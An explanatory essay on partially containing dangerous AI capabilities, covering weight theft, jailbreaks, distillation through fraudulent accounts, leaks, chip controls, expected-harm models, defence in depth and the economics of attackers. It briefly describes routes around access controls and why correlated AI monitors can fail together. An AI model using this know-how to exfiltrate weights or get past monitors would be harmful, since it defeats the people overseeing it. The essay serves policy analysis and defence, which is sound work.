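# Partial Containment of Dangerous AI Capabilities: What Imperfect Access Controls Achieve

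## What does it mean to contain an AI capability partially?

Partial containment means restricting access to an AI capability in ways that should stop or slow some actors but not all of them. A capability is something an AI model can do, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers and governments can restrict a dangerous capability in several ways, but each sometimes fails because thieves copy files, staff reveal secrets, customers lie about who they are, or rivals abroad build the same capability. The question is whether a restriction that some people will get around still reduces the harm the capability does and, if so, by how much, for how long, and who is made worse off by the restriction.

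### Models, weights and access

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long series of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The weights encode what the model has learned, as the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, put it in a 2024 report on open models.

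Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained model without gathering the data, paying for the training or doing the years of research. The thief then needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

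A developer can share a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and users send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API). The provider can watch the traffic, refuse a request and close an account. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights.

NTIA described three consequences of open release. First, users can customise the model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) at a fraction of the original cost. A clinic can use this to adapt the model to its patients' language, but a criminal can also use it to remove the model's refusals. Second, the developer can no longer control or monitor users. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented machines, which helps a bank that must not share its data but also helps people who want to hide what they are doing.

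Nobody can take back an open release of a model's weights. The French company Mistral AI, for example, published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single operator can delete a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda drawn up by AI scientists from several countries, treats the spread of public weights as international and irreversible, so nobody can rely on prevention alone after release. Hosting sites can still put up a weak barrier by delisting the model. This retrieves no copies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as a significant obstacle to many casual misusers.

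A developer can also choose an arrangement between these two, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages and checking for problems at each stage before going further.

### Four things to restrict, and how each gets out

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to limit the spread of dangerous models, including securing the weights, protecting research secrets and giving controlled access to a limited set of users. These measures restrict weights, research methods and the use of hosted models. The supply of chips is the fourth main thing to restrict. Each of the four has its own routes, meaning ways to obtain the capability.

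**Weights** get out through theft, a leak or the developer's decision to publish them. RAND counted 38 attack methods in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked permanently. It helps defenders that the files of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and that most employees can do their work without reading the raw file.

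**Use of a hosted model** is harder to confine, because outsiders can gain the capability without obtaining the model file. They can pose as ordinary customers, or find wording that gets the model to ignore its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). A competitor can also imitate the model by distillation, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which got around the company's ban on sales in China by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the laboratory redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The attribution and figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter.

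**Research methods** are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Unlike weights, which sit in one file, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are so compact that an engineer could disclose one in a phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to such methods and identifies 44 kinds of attack. The 20 experts consulted thought that several of these, including the use of exposed passwords and leaks by former employees, were feasible even for amateurs, though this is their judgment and not a count of real thefts. A stolen method is not a working model, so it is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For an actor who has those, it may be worth more than any single set of weights, since it improves every model that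 actor trains afterwards.

**Chips** are the only physical item of the four, so nobody can copy one over a network. But someone who cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent time on them from a cloud service. Chip restrictions also weaken as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. On that trend, a capability that a chip limit puts out of reach today will be within reach of more people next year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that once a dangerous model exists, containing it means restricting the hardware that can run it, which is substantially harder than restricting the hardware that can train one. Anthropic, by contrast, argues in favor of chip controls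 because they limit imitation as well as training, since large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

Better engineering can narrow many of these routes, but it can't do much about the reasons they exist. A copy of a file is as good as the original, and taking one leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft and could not undo it. Laboratory staff and users also need access to a model for it to be useful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that a handful of outsiders, one of them a contractor, had reached a model reserved for about 40 companies. The article quoted a security chief who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because so many people inside those companies likely had access.

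The last reason is that rivals work on the same problems and find the same answers, so even a developer with perfect security would eventually lose exclusive possession of a capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a method's "shelf life", which ends when someone else discovers the method or something better replaces it, and which may last weeks or years. Rivals can catch up with whole models too. CBS News (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the capability gap with the United States.

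### Who wants access

Actors who lack a capability differ widely in what they can do to get it. Opportunistic misusers take what is easy to find and otherwise give up. Organised criminals have money, skilled people and a reason to persist. States also have intelligence services and the power to shield their hackers from prosecution. RAND divides attackers more finely, into five classes of "operational capacity" based on the effort that goes into a single operation.

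| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
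| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Opportunists fall mostly into the first two classes, organised criminals into the third and states into the last two. RAND matches each class with a level of security that should probably stop it. The scale ranks actors by their ability to break into an organisation, which is different from their ability to obtain a capability. A hobbyist who could never break into a laboratory can download an open-weight model as easily as an intelligence agency can. So the order in which actors acquire a capability depends on which routes are open, and a single public release can remove the differences between actors.

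Restrictions also affect a fourth group, defenders. They include the volunteers who maintain widely used software and the security staff of hospitals and banks, who could use a model to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of access to AI for cyber defence, holds that restricting a capability significantly reduces misuse, but warns that tight restriction excludes independent researchers, small security firms and other defenders without institutional backing, some of whom have the skill to use the model well. Denying access does not sort people by intention, and the actor shut out may be, in the words of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), "an excluded defender, an opportunistic attacker, or both".

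### Between full containment and none

Full containment aims to keep a capability from every unauthorised actor indefinitely, so a single successful attack defeats it. At the other extreme, a developer publishes the weights without restriction and leaves society to cope with whatever follows. Partial containment accepts that some actors will get through, and its supporters claim three benefits for it. Actors obtain the capability later than they otherwise would. Fewer of them should hold it at any given moment, which leaves fewer people who might use it recklessly or maliciously. Those who do obtain it need more money or skill, or must run a greater risk of arrest. On this last point, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting models from states, said in *Security* that laboratories can at least make an attack "a lot more expensive" (Thiergart, 2025).

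The three do not always occur together. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights a month after training and keeps them to itself. Full containment has failed, and the restriction has delayed that state by only a month. But criminals and hobbyists still don't have the weights, so there are two holders instead of one. If the thief posts the file online instead, everyone with enough chips becomes a potential holder, and the restriction has delayed them by only a month too. What happens after the first failure can matter as much as how likely that failure was.

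Safe makers have long accepted that no safe is impregnable. The US government rates containers for classified papers by how long they resist attack. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists a Class 5 container as resisting forced entry for 10 minutes, covert entry for 30 minutes, and surreptitious entry for 20 hours. Covert entry leaves traces that only an expert inspection would find, and surreptitious entry leaves none.

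*§ 2001.43 Storage*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a supplemental control in addition to the safe itself when the safe holds Top Secret papers, such as an inspection every two hours or an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes. An intruder who needs 20 hours to open the safe without leaving a trace would have to work through about ten inspections. If covert entry takes 30 minutes, guards responding to the alarm would arrive by the time the intruder was halfway done. But a burglar with power tools and no interest in secrecy could open the safe before anyone arrived, and the owners would only find out what they had lost.

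People who reject a measure because it is imperfect overlook what it can still achieve. Economists call this the nirvana fallacy, the error of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one instead of with the real alternatives. In debates about AI, it usually takes the form "someone will get it anyway, so the restriction is pointless". That conclusion follows only if everyone who matters will get the capability, and will get it as soon and as easily as they would without the restriction. Sometimes both conditions hold. A critic who shows that the only actor able to get through is also the one most likely to do harm has not committed the fallacy.

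Not every barrier helps. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. NTIA generalises the point with "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Where an equally good substitute is freely available, restricting one more model may achieve very little, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one. A barrier can also do net harm. *Asymmetry by Design* describes an "offensive overhang", in which most defenders go without the newest capabilities while leading states and companies advance rapidly. And a delay protects people only if somebody uses it, so the same safe, with its 20-hour rating, offers little protection in a building that nobody will visit until Monday.

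## How can a barrier that sometimes fails still lower risk?

Risk analysts measure a danger by its expected harm. They multiply the damage each possible event would do by the chance that it happens, then add up the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected harm for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack from four factors: how many actors would attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

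An access control works on a further factor, the chance that an actor has the capability at all. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes a term of this kind, whose value depends on how a developer releases a model. For one group of actors, and counting all of an actor's attempts as one, the formula is:

expected harm = number who would do harm × chance of access by a given date × chance of success given access × damage per success

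Total risk is the sum of each group's expected harm. A group's expected harm is a product of factors, so halving any one of them halves that harm, and no factor has to reach zero for the risk to fall.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. A control that removed only half of the added risk would leave the yearly risk at 0.9%, three times the starting level, but would prevent 600 expected deaths a year.

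The sum over groups matters because restrictions hold some groups back more than others. In the invented example below, everyone has access if there is no restriction, whereas with a restriction, 10% of opportunists, 50% of criminal groups and 90% of states gain access within a year.

| Group | Number who would do harm | Chance of success given access | Damage per success | Expected harm, unrestricted | Chance of access, restricted | Expected harm, restricted |
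|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 20% | $5 million | $50 million | 50% | $25 million |
| States | 4 | 50% | $20 million | $40 million | 90% | $36 million |
| Total | 1,054 | | | $100 million | | $62 million |

The restriction keeps out 88% of the people and groups who would do harm, but expected harm falls by only 38%, because those who get through are the most likely to succeed and do the most damage. A developer who reports only the first figure exaggerates what the restriction achieves. The restriction still lowers expected harm by $38 million, so it isn't pointless, even though nearly every state got the model.

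The formula is better for comparing policies than for producing a reliable estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts gave Murray and colleagues estimates for one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The factors can also affect one another. A restriction that shuts out the people who repair software may raise the attackers' chance of success, and one that makes access expensive may change how many actors attempt an attack.

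### How routes add up

In the simplest model of access, an actor who lacks a capability is equally likely to obtain it on any given day, however long they have already waited. The acquisition rate, λ, is that chance per unit of time. The average wait is then 1/λ, and the chance of access by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 a year, the average wait is one year, but only 63% of actors get the capability within the first year. Half have it after little more than eight months, and a few wait several years.

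Most actors have several routes open and need only one to work. If the routes are independent, their rates add. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* combines them this way in its model of who gains and loses from a restriction. Suppose an actor could obtain a model by theft at a rate of 0.2 a year, through a leak at 0.2, and by imitation at 0.6. The total rate is 1 a year, so the average wait is one year. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

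| Improvement | Total rate per year | Average wait | Chance of access within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1 year | 63% | 99% |
| Halve theft | 0.9 | 1.11 years | 59% | 99% |
| Halve imitation | 0.7 | 1.43 years | 50% | 97% |
| Stop theft and leaks completely | 0.6 | 1.67 years | 45% | 95% |
| Halve all three | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | 92% |

Halving theft adds about six weeks to the average wait, while halving imitation adds about five months. Stopping all theft and leaks could not raise the average wait above 1.67 years, because imitation would continue. The easiest route limits what guarding the others can achieve, so moderate progress on all three routes lengthens the wait more in this example than stopping theft and leaks entirely. Some of the easiest routes are also outside the developer's control. If a rival is likely to publish an equally capable model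 within months, none of the improvements in the table will make much difference.

As the last column shows, the actor almost certainly has the capability after five years, whatever the developer did. At these rates, restriction delays actors but hardly lowers the chance that they eventually get the capability.

Leak rates add across holders of a model as well as across routes. If a developer shares a model with 40 companies, and each has an independent leak rate of 0.025 a year, each company is a safe partner on its own because it would go 40 years on average without a leak. Together, the 40 companies would average one leak a year.

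Real rates are unlikely to stay constant. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A group that could not build its own model in the first year may be able to in the third, so the rate for independent development starts low and climbs. A constant rate set at the long-run average would overstate the danger early on and understate it later.

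Many routes also consist of several steps. A thief may have to steal the weights and then find the chips to run them. If each step takes six months on average, the route takes a year on average, the same as a one-step route with a rate of 1. But the chance of completing both steps in the first month is only about 1.2%, compared with 8% for the single step. By the end of the first year, the chances are nearly equal, at 59% and 63%. An extra step therefore helps most in the first weeks after a model appears, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

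### When is a delay worth having?

If most determined actors will eventually get a capability, the value of a restriction depends on what changes in the meantime. Suppose attackers would do $80 million of damage in the first year after a model appears, and improving defences halve the yearly damage each year. Without a restriction, the losses are $80 million, then $40 million, then $20 million and so on, for a total of $160 million. If a restriction keeps the attackers out for the first year, the losses start at $40 million and total $80 million. A second year of delay would reduce the total to $40 million.

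Now suppose that defences never improve, so the attackers do $80 million of damage every year from the day they get in. Delaying them by a year prevents only the first year's damage, which reduces losses over ten years from $800 million to $720 million, or by a tenth.

The delay saves $80 million in both cases. With improving defences, the first year is the worst and accounts for half of the total damage, whereas with static defences it is one bad year among many. The difference is greater for an actor who will strike once, as soon as possible. A year's delay permanently halves the expected damage from that strike if defences are improving, but if they are static, it gives people a year of safety, which has some value, and then the strike does the same damage.

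*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a related distinction, which it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, like the risk of an asteroid strike for a planet that cannot deflect asteroids. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. If criminals have a hacking tool and hospitals have no defence against it, the world faces a state risk, so shortening the time that hospitals are exposed reduces the harm directly. If the danger comes from first using a new capability, delaying that use helps only if someone makes it safer in the meantime.

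The halving example also assumes that defences improve before the attackers arrive. If hospitals repair their systems only after the first attacks, attackers who arrive a year later face the same defences they would have faced at the start.

Delay helps less when nobody knows how to defend against a threat. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper about deliberately caused pandemics, Esvelt (2022) sorts new biological technologies by whether anyone can build a countermeasure. Some are slow and easy to detect, and existing technology can counter them. For others, a countermeasure looks feasible but does not exist yet, and Esvelt advises researchers who discover such a threat to keep quiet while they develop one. Delay is most valuable here, because it only has to last until the countermeasure is ready. For the worst threats, no current or near-future technology would protect a whole population,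 and researchers can only refrain from disclosure and look for safer alternatives. Delay must then last until someone finds a defence that nobody can yet describe, and Esvelt warns that even highly classified information "can seldom be protected forever".

### Layers, and what breaks them

When an actor can choose between routes, the rates add, but the chances of failure multiply when the actor has to get past several barriers on the same route. Someone stealing a weights file might have to get past a login, then a limit on which accounts can read the file, then an alarm on large transfers. If each of these fails 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, or once in 125 attempts.

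Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these fully prevents infection, but together they reduce it substantially. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection each one adds. It gives the same multiplication rule but warns that the result needs correcting wherever the layers do not fail independently.

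That correction can be enormous. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. The same calculation applies to locks and alarms.

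Most real systems fall between these two cases. For example, the three barriers might each still fail 20% of the time, but in 5% of attempts the thief has an administrator's password that opens all of them. Testing each barrier on its own would find no difference, but the chance that all three fail is now about 5.4%, nearly seven times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality, which the password also opens, would only reduce this to 5.1%. Adding one that fails half the time but does not depend on the password would instead reduce it to 2.7%. Dung and Mai likewise advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones.

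AI developers have a particular reason to worry about shared weaknesses, since they increasingly use AI models to write, check and guard their software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models do all three jobs, the model writing the software can introduce a flaw that the model guarding it misses and the model testing it never looks for. It cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Three AI monitors may therefore provide little more protection than one.

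Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 55%. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself, since it focuses on preventing accidents. In an accident, the gaps in the layers line up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for places where they line up. If nobody notices a failed attempt, the attacker can make another 99, but a barrier that sets off an alarm may allow only a few.

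The most independent layers are often outside the AI company. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA could cut unauthorised access to dangerous sequences more than 100-fold. If a control on an AI model stops half of the people who want its help with a biological weapon, and screening stops 99% of the rest, one in 200 gets past both. A stolen password at an AI company doesn't weaken a DNA supplier's checks, so it is reasonable to assume the two layers are independent unless the model can also help its user evade the screening.

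### Is one leak enough?

So far we have assumed that each actor must obtain the capability separately. But weights and methods are information, so one thief can supply everyone else. Critics of partial containment argue that for a sufficiently dangerous model, only the date of the first leak matters.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develops this argument furthest in *The Closing Window*. It concerns "catastrophically dangerous" models, including those that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, and governments could find and monitor the few facilities of that size. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, so preventing its use would mean monitoring even very small clusters. If a model can do AI research, running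 it may be enough to produce better methods, and with them more dangerous successors.

Barnett argues that deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody can prove that a deletion is complete and a rival government would have to take it on trust. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Someone might extract a copy by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, and the developer, who has the easiest access, may be the one who wants to keep a copy. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models by capping the computing power used in training and moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Existing models, which are not dangerous in this sense, could keep running.

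*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and two colleagues, lists models that run only on particular hardware as a possible technical remedy, because a stolen copy would be hard to use elsewhere. The paper puts such models in its lowest class of technological readiness, for methods that do not yet have a working prototype.

Defenders of partial containment have three replies. One is that a thief may not publish the model. A state that steals a model to gain an advantage would lose that advantage by posting the file online. Esvelt similarly observes that powerful nations and rogue states both have an interest in keeping pandemic agents from others, and that extremists who want them for coercion have no interest in spreading the blueprints.

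How much this helps depends on how many thieves there are and how they behave. Suppose 20 actors each have an acquisition rate of 0.1 a year. The chance that at least one of them has the model within a year is 86%. The chance that the model is public by then is 9% if one thief in 20 would publish it, but 62% if half of them would. If spies are the main danger, a restriction can fail against one actor and still work against thousands of others. It offers much less protection against activists or criminals who want an audience. Barnett accepts that authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group had the weights, but says they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Others may also steal the model from each thief.

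Another reply is that using a model at scale still takes many chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers the case where AI models improve mainly by doing more computation for each answer. If this computation grew 100-fold, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies at once. Most of the cost would then come from running the model, so a thief would save little by stealing the weights. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output from such a model, though it also expects smaller models to be easier to steal. Ord's scenario assumed that training would stall at about the level of GPT-5, which it has not. But the reply still applies to any model that is expensive to run, because a large criminal operation might want thousands of copies and Barnett's few chips are only enough for one.

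Ord also identifies an exception for actors who need excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as gathering the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Such an actor can afford a high price per answer and may not need the best model, since a weaker one that computes for longer can sometimes match it. In this case, more computation per answer makes the problem worse, because more of the models already in circulation become good enough.

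The remaining reply is that if a leak happens later, defences will have improved by then. As in the halving example, this applies to software flaws, which people can repair, but not to a weapon that nobody knows how to stop.

Together, these replies make a good case for partial containment where the harm comes from many separate attacks that each do limited damage, attackers need scale, and defenders can fix the weaknesses they find. Fraud, extortion and most hacking for profit are like this. If a restriction halves the number of groups with access for a year, there are fewer victims that year, and the groups that get access later find fewer unrepaired systems. If the capability leaks to one gang, keeping the others out still helps, unless that gang publishes it.

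Barnett's side is right about one-time harms that a single actor could cause with little computing power and for which there is no defence. If 100 actors would use such a capability, and each has an independent 1% chance of obtaining it in a given year, the chance that at least one obtains it that year is 63%. Cutting each actor's chance to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%. That reduction is valuable, but no government would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe each year. The case is less clear for a model that could run AI research without human help. A small group with a few chips would probably make slow progress, so the second reply has some merit, but a state with a large stock of chips could use a stolen copy at once.

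Not training the model avoids these problems only as long as nobody else trains it. A developer acting alone cannot ensure that, so Barnett calls for an international agreement with inspections. The barrier to training would also weaken over time. At the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. At the highest, a factor of 60 a year, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. Barnett therefore also calls for limits on AI research if the restraint is to last more than a few months. If someone has already trained such a model, Barnett's minimum response is to monitor how the developer uses it and to keep watching for theft, though the weights may have been stolen before monitoring began.

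## Does a higher cost stop attackers?

Supporters of partial containment expect it to make dangerous capabilities more expensive as well as delay access to them. Economists have studied how costs affect attackers and defenders in computer security since the early 2000s. Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. One line of the economists' research began as an attempt to explain why.

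### Why most careless users escape

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average, and that the average includes everyone whose defences hold and everyone with nothing worth taking. Each person who takes a precaution lowers the average profit, which gives careless users some protection too. The defenders' efforts therefore add up, whereas security engineers often assume that an intruder will try every way into a system until one works, so the weakest point decides the outcome.

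Knowing a dog's name, for example, may occasionally open its owner's bank account. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose the research costs $5 per person, and one account in 10,000 opens and yields $2,000. The attacker would spend $5 million to steal $200,000. The 100 people with guessable passwords would each be easy to rob, but they keep their money because finding them costs more than an attacker would gain.

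Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash, and the second is often harder than getting in. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice. An attacker can ignore the condition only if the prize is infinitely valuable or the attack costs nothing, and Herley thought neither was true of ordinary cybercrime.

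Attackers can keep the cost per person very low by sending everyone the same message, since doubling the size of a spam campaign adds little to its cost. But a message that reaches millions also alerts defenders and rival criminals. Any attack that takes effort for each victim, such as a letter that mentions the victim's employer, costs about twice as much for twice as many people. Such an attack makes money only if the attacker has a cheap way to pick out profitable victims.

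### Why scarcity hurts attackers so much

An attacker cannot see directly who will be profitable and has to rely on signs such as an address or an occupation. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the sign must be 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. By comparison, a mammogram, after decades of refinement, is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it.

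The same sign also becomes less reliable as profitable people become rarer. If it is right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is profitable, it is right only about 0.9% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09%, from an approximation that breaks down at a probability as high as 90%.)

A tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets cuts an attacker's return more than tenfold. In the invented example below, an attacker chooses from a million people. Each attempt costs $50 and each success brings in $1,000. The attacker can pick targets using a loose sign, which fits 80% of the profitable people and 10% of the others, or a strict sign, which fits 10% of the profitable people and 0.1% of the others.

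| Profitable people | Sign used | Attempts | Successes | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Loose | 107,000 | 8,000 | $2.65 million |
| 10,000 | Strict | 1,990 | 1,000 | $0.90 million |
| 1,000 | Loose | 100,700 | 800 | −$4.24 million |
| 1,000 | Strict | 1,099 | 100 | $0.045 million |

When profitable people are ten times rarer, an attacker who relies on the loose sign loses money. The attacker has to use the strict sign, which misses 90% of the profitable people, and the best possible profit falls by a factor of nearly 60, from $2.65 million to $45,000. A defence that works for nine potential victims in ten therefore protects most of the remaining tenth too. In the journal version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley suggests making the search even harder with decoys, such as fake bank accounts that exist only to waste attackers' effort.

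### Do real attackers economise?

Attackers usually break into software with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one particular flaw. Writing an exploit costs much more than reusing it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes a profit-seeking attacker who pays a large fixed cost for the first exploit and then earns income from the computers it works on. In the model, that income shrinks as owners fix the flaw, and the attacker writes or buys another exploit only when the old one no longer brings in enough.

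In this model, attackers wait longer to replace an exploit if a new one is expensive compared with what they earn from each computer, and less time if the new one reaches many computers that the old one cannot. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new computers, because the first already works on every computer running that version. The researchers therefore predicted that attackers who target the general public would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and take more than 100 days to replace a working exploit.

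The researchers tested this with records from Symantec, a security company whose products had detected attacks on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They paired earlier attacks with later ones on similar computers and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw, a flaw in a different version of the program, or a different flaw in the same version. The main analysis covered about 2.3 million observations.

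Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploits. Second exploits for the same version were the rarest kind for browser plug-ins, as predicted, but the differences for servers were too small to be conclusive. A single pair of flaws explained why Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the prediction. The code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the additional exploit took almost no work, and attackers didn't hold back as they did when new exploits took a lot of work.

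The evidence is weaker on why attackers behave this way. Allodi and colleagues could not observe costs or income, so they used the difficulty and severity of each flaw as stand-ins. Their fullest model explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. A shortage of time among the few people able to write exploits could also explain the behavior, but the researchers think this unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets.

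For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) spent more than six months building a reputation in Russian hacking forums to get into one such market and see its prices. The 38 exploit packages for sale there cost about $2,400 on average. As a rule of thumb, when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a mass scale halved. This is a correlation in a single market, but it is consistent with the Symantec data.

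Both studies concern attacks on the public at large. Groups that target a particular organisation adapt their methods to it and account for a small fraction of all attacks. Allodi doubts that anyone can meaningfully assign probabilities to what these groups will do.

### How much should a defender spend?

Even if making attacks harder deters some attackers, a defender has to decide how much to spend on security. The standard answer comes from a model that accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In the model, a breach of a company's information would cost it L dollars, and the chance of a breach without further security is v. Spending z dollars on security lowers that chance, but each additional dollar helps less than the one before.

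One formula with this property sets the chance of a breach at v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

vL/(αz + 1) + z

Spending is optimal when another dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, so αz + 1 = √(αvL). With a 50% initial chance of a breach (v), a loss of $100 million (L) and α equal to 1 per million dollars, αz + 1 is √50, or about 7.07. The company should therefore spend about $6.1 million, which leaves a 7% chance of a breach.

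| Spending | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million | 25% | $25 million | $26 million |
| $6.1 million | 7% | $7 million | $13.1 million |
| $9 million | 5% | $5 million | $14 million |
| $49 million | 1% | $1 million | $50 million |

A company that insisted on reducing the chance of a breach to 1% would end up no better off than one that spent nothing on security. Imperfect security is the sensible choice for a company that bears the whole loss itself.

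Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of formulas, the best spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the initial expected loss. In the example, that ceiling is $18.4 million, far above the best spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, explains that the result depends on diminishing returns and on the assumption that spending can bring the chance of a breach close to zero but never to zero. Mathematicians have extended the rule to many other formulas and found some for which it fails.

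The original model also treats the number of attacks as fixed, whereas the work on attackers' profits suggests that better security deters some attackers. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) builds on an earlier model by Matsuura in which security spending reduces the number of attacks as well as their chance of success. When this effect is strong, heavy spending can be worthwhile even on very vulnerable information, where the original model might show it to be a poor investment. The paper adds the possibility that a public security rating would lead attackers not to target a company, but this is an assumption of its model, and the paper has no data on it.

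### When other people bear the loss

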